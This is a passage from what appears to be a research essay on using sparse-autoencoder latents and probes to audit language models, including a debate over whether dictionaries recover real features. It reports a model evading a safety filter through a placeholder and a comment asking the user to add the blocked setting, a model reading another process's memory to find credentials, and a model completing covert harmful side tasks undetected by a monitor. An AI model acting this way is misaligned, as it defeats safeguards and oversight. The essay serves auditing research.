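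An auditor may not need to combine steps if the model represents the plan while carrying them out. The Mythos Preview card describes a suggestive case in which a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model instead left a placeholder for it and wrote a comment telling the user to add the setting. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired on the comment, although its text mentioned neither. The activations at this one step seem to have contained information about the whole workaround.

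In another episode, the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and searched for them. A latent for security risks fired when the model first inspected another process, and fired more strongly as it tried to read that process's memory. When Anthropic suppressed a related latent for unsafe code, the model used ordinary methods. Moderately strengthening that latent also reduced the search, because the model more often refused to continue. An auditor who expected a stronger latent to produce more of the behaviour would have misread its role.

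These cases don't test whether step detectors can identify a harmful whole. A test would need honest transcripts containing the same steps, and a count of how often the latents distinguished them from harmful ones. SHADE-Arena, a set of long tasks that each come with a harmful side task, could supply suitable transcripts. In the September card, a language model monitored these tasks by reading the entire transcript. Mythos 5.1, instructed to avoid suspicion, completed the side task undetected in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and about 25% when it couldn't. Researchers could compare the step latents' performance with this monitor's.

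### The case against using dictionaries

Some critics doubt that dictionary latents correspond to a model's features at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. If real dictionaries are that incomplete, repairing the relations between their latents won't help much. An auditor could use linear probes to detect known dangers and question the model to find unknown ones, without training a dictionary.

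The recovery figures depend heavily on the data. A standard SAE found every feature in the test from *When Trees Are Not Enough*, where the data didn't require superposition. Nobody knows which artificial test is closer to a language model. Wu and Che's results show that an auditor can use a dictionary to find a planted objective even if the dictionary hasn't recovered every feature.

The alternatives to SAEs also have limits. A probe needs a concept to look for and labelled examples, and questioning the model works only if its answers show the behaviour. Smith and colleagues reduced their work on SAEs after their results, but still recommend them for exploring unexplained failures. Peng and colleagues accept that researchers who care mainly about known concepts may have little reason to invest in SAEs.

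An auditor can use latents and probes together. In the hypothetical example, noticing the "made-up measurements" latent could prompt the auditor to collect and label cases of invented results. A probe trained on those cases could then do the monitoring, so it wouldn't depend on the latent, which fired on only three of the eight.
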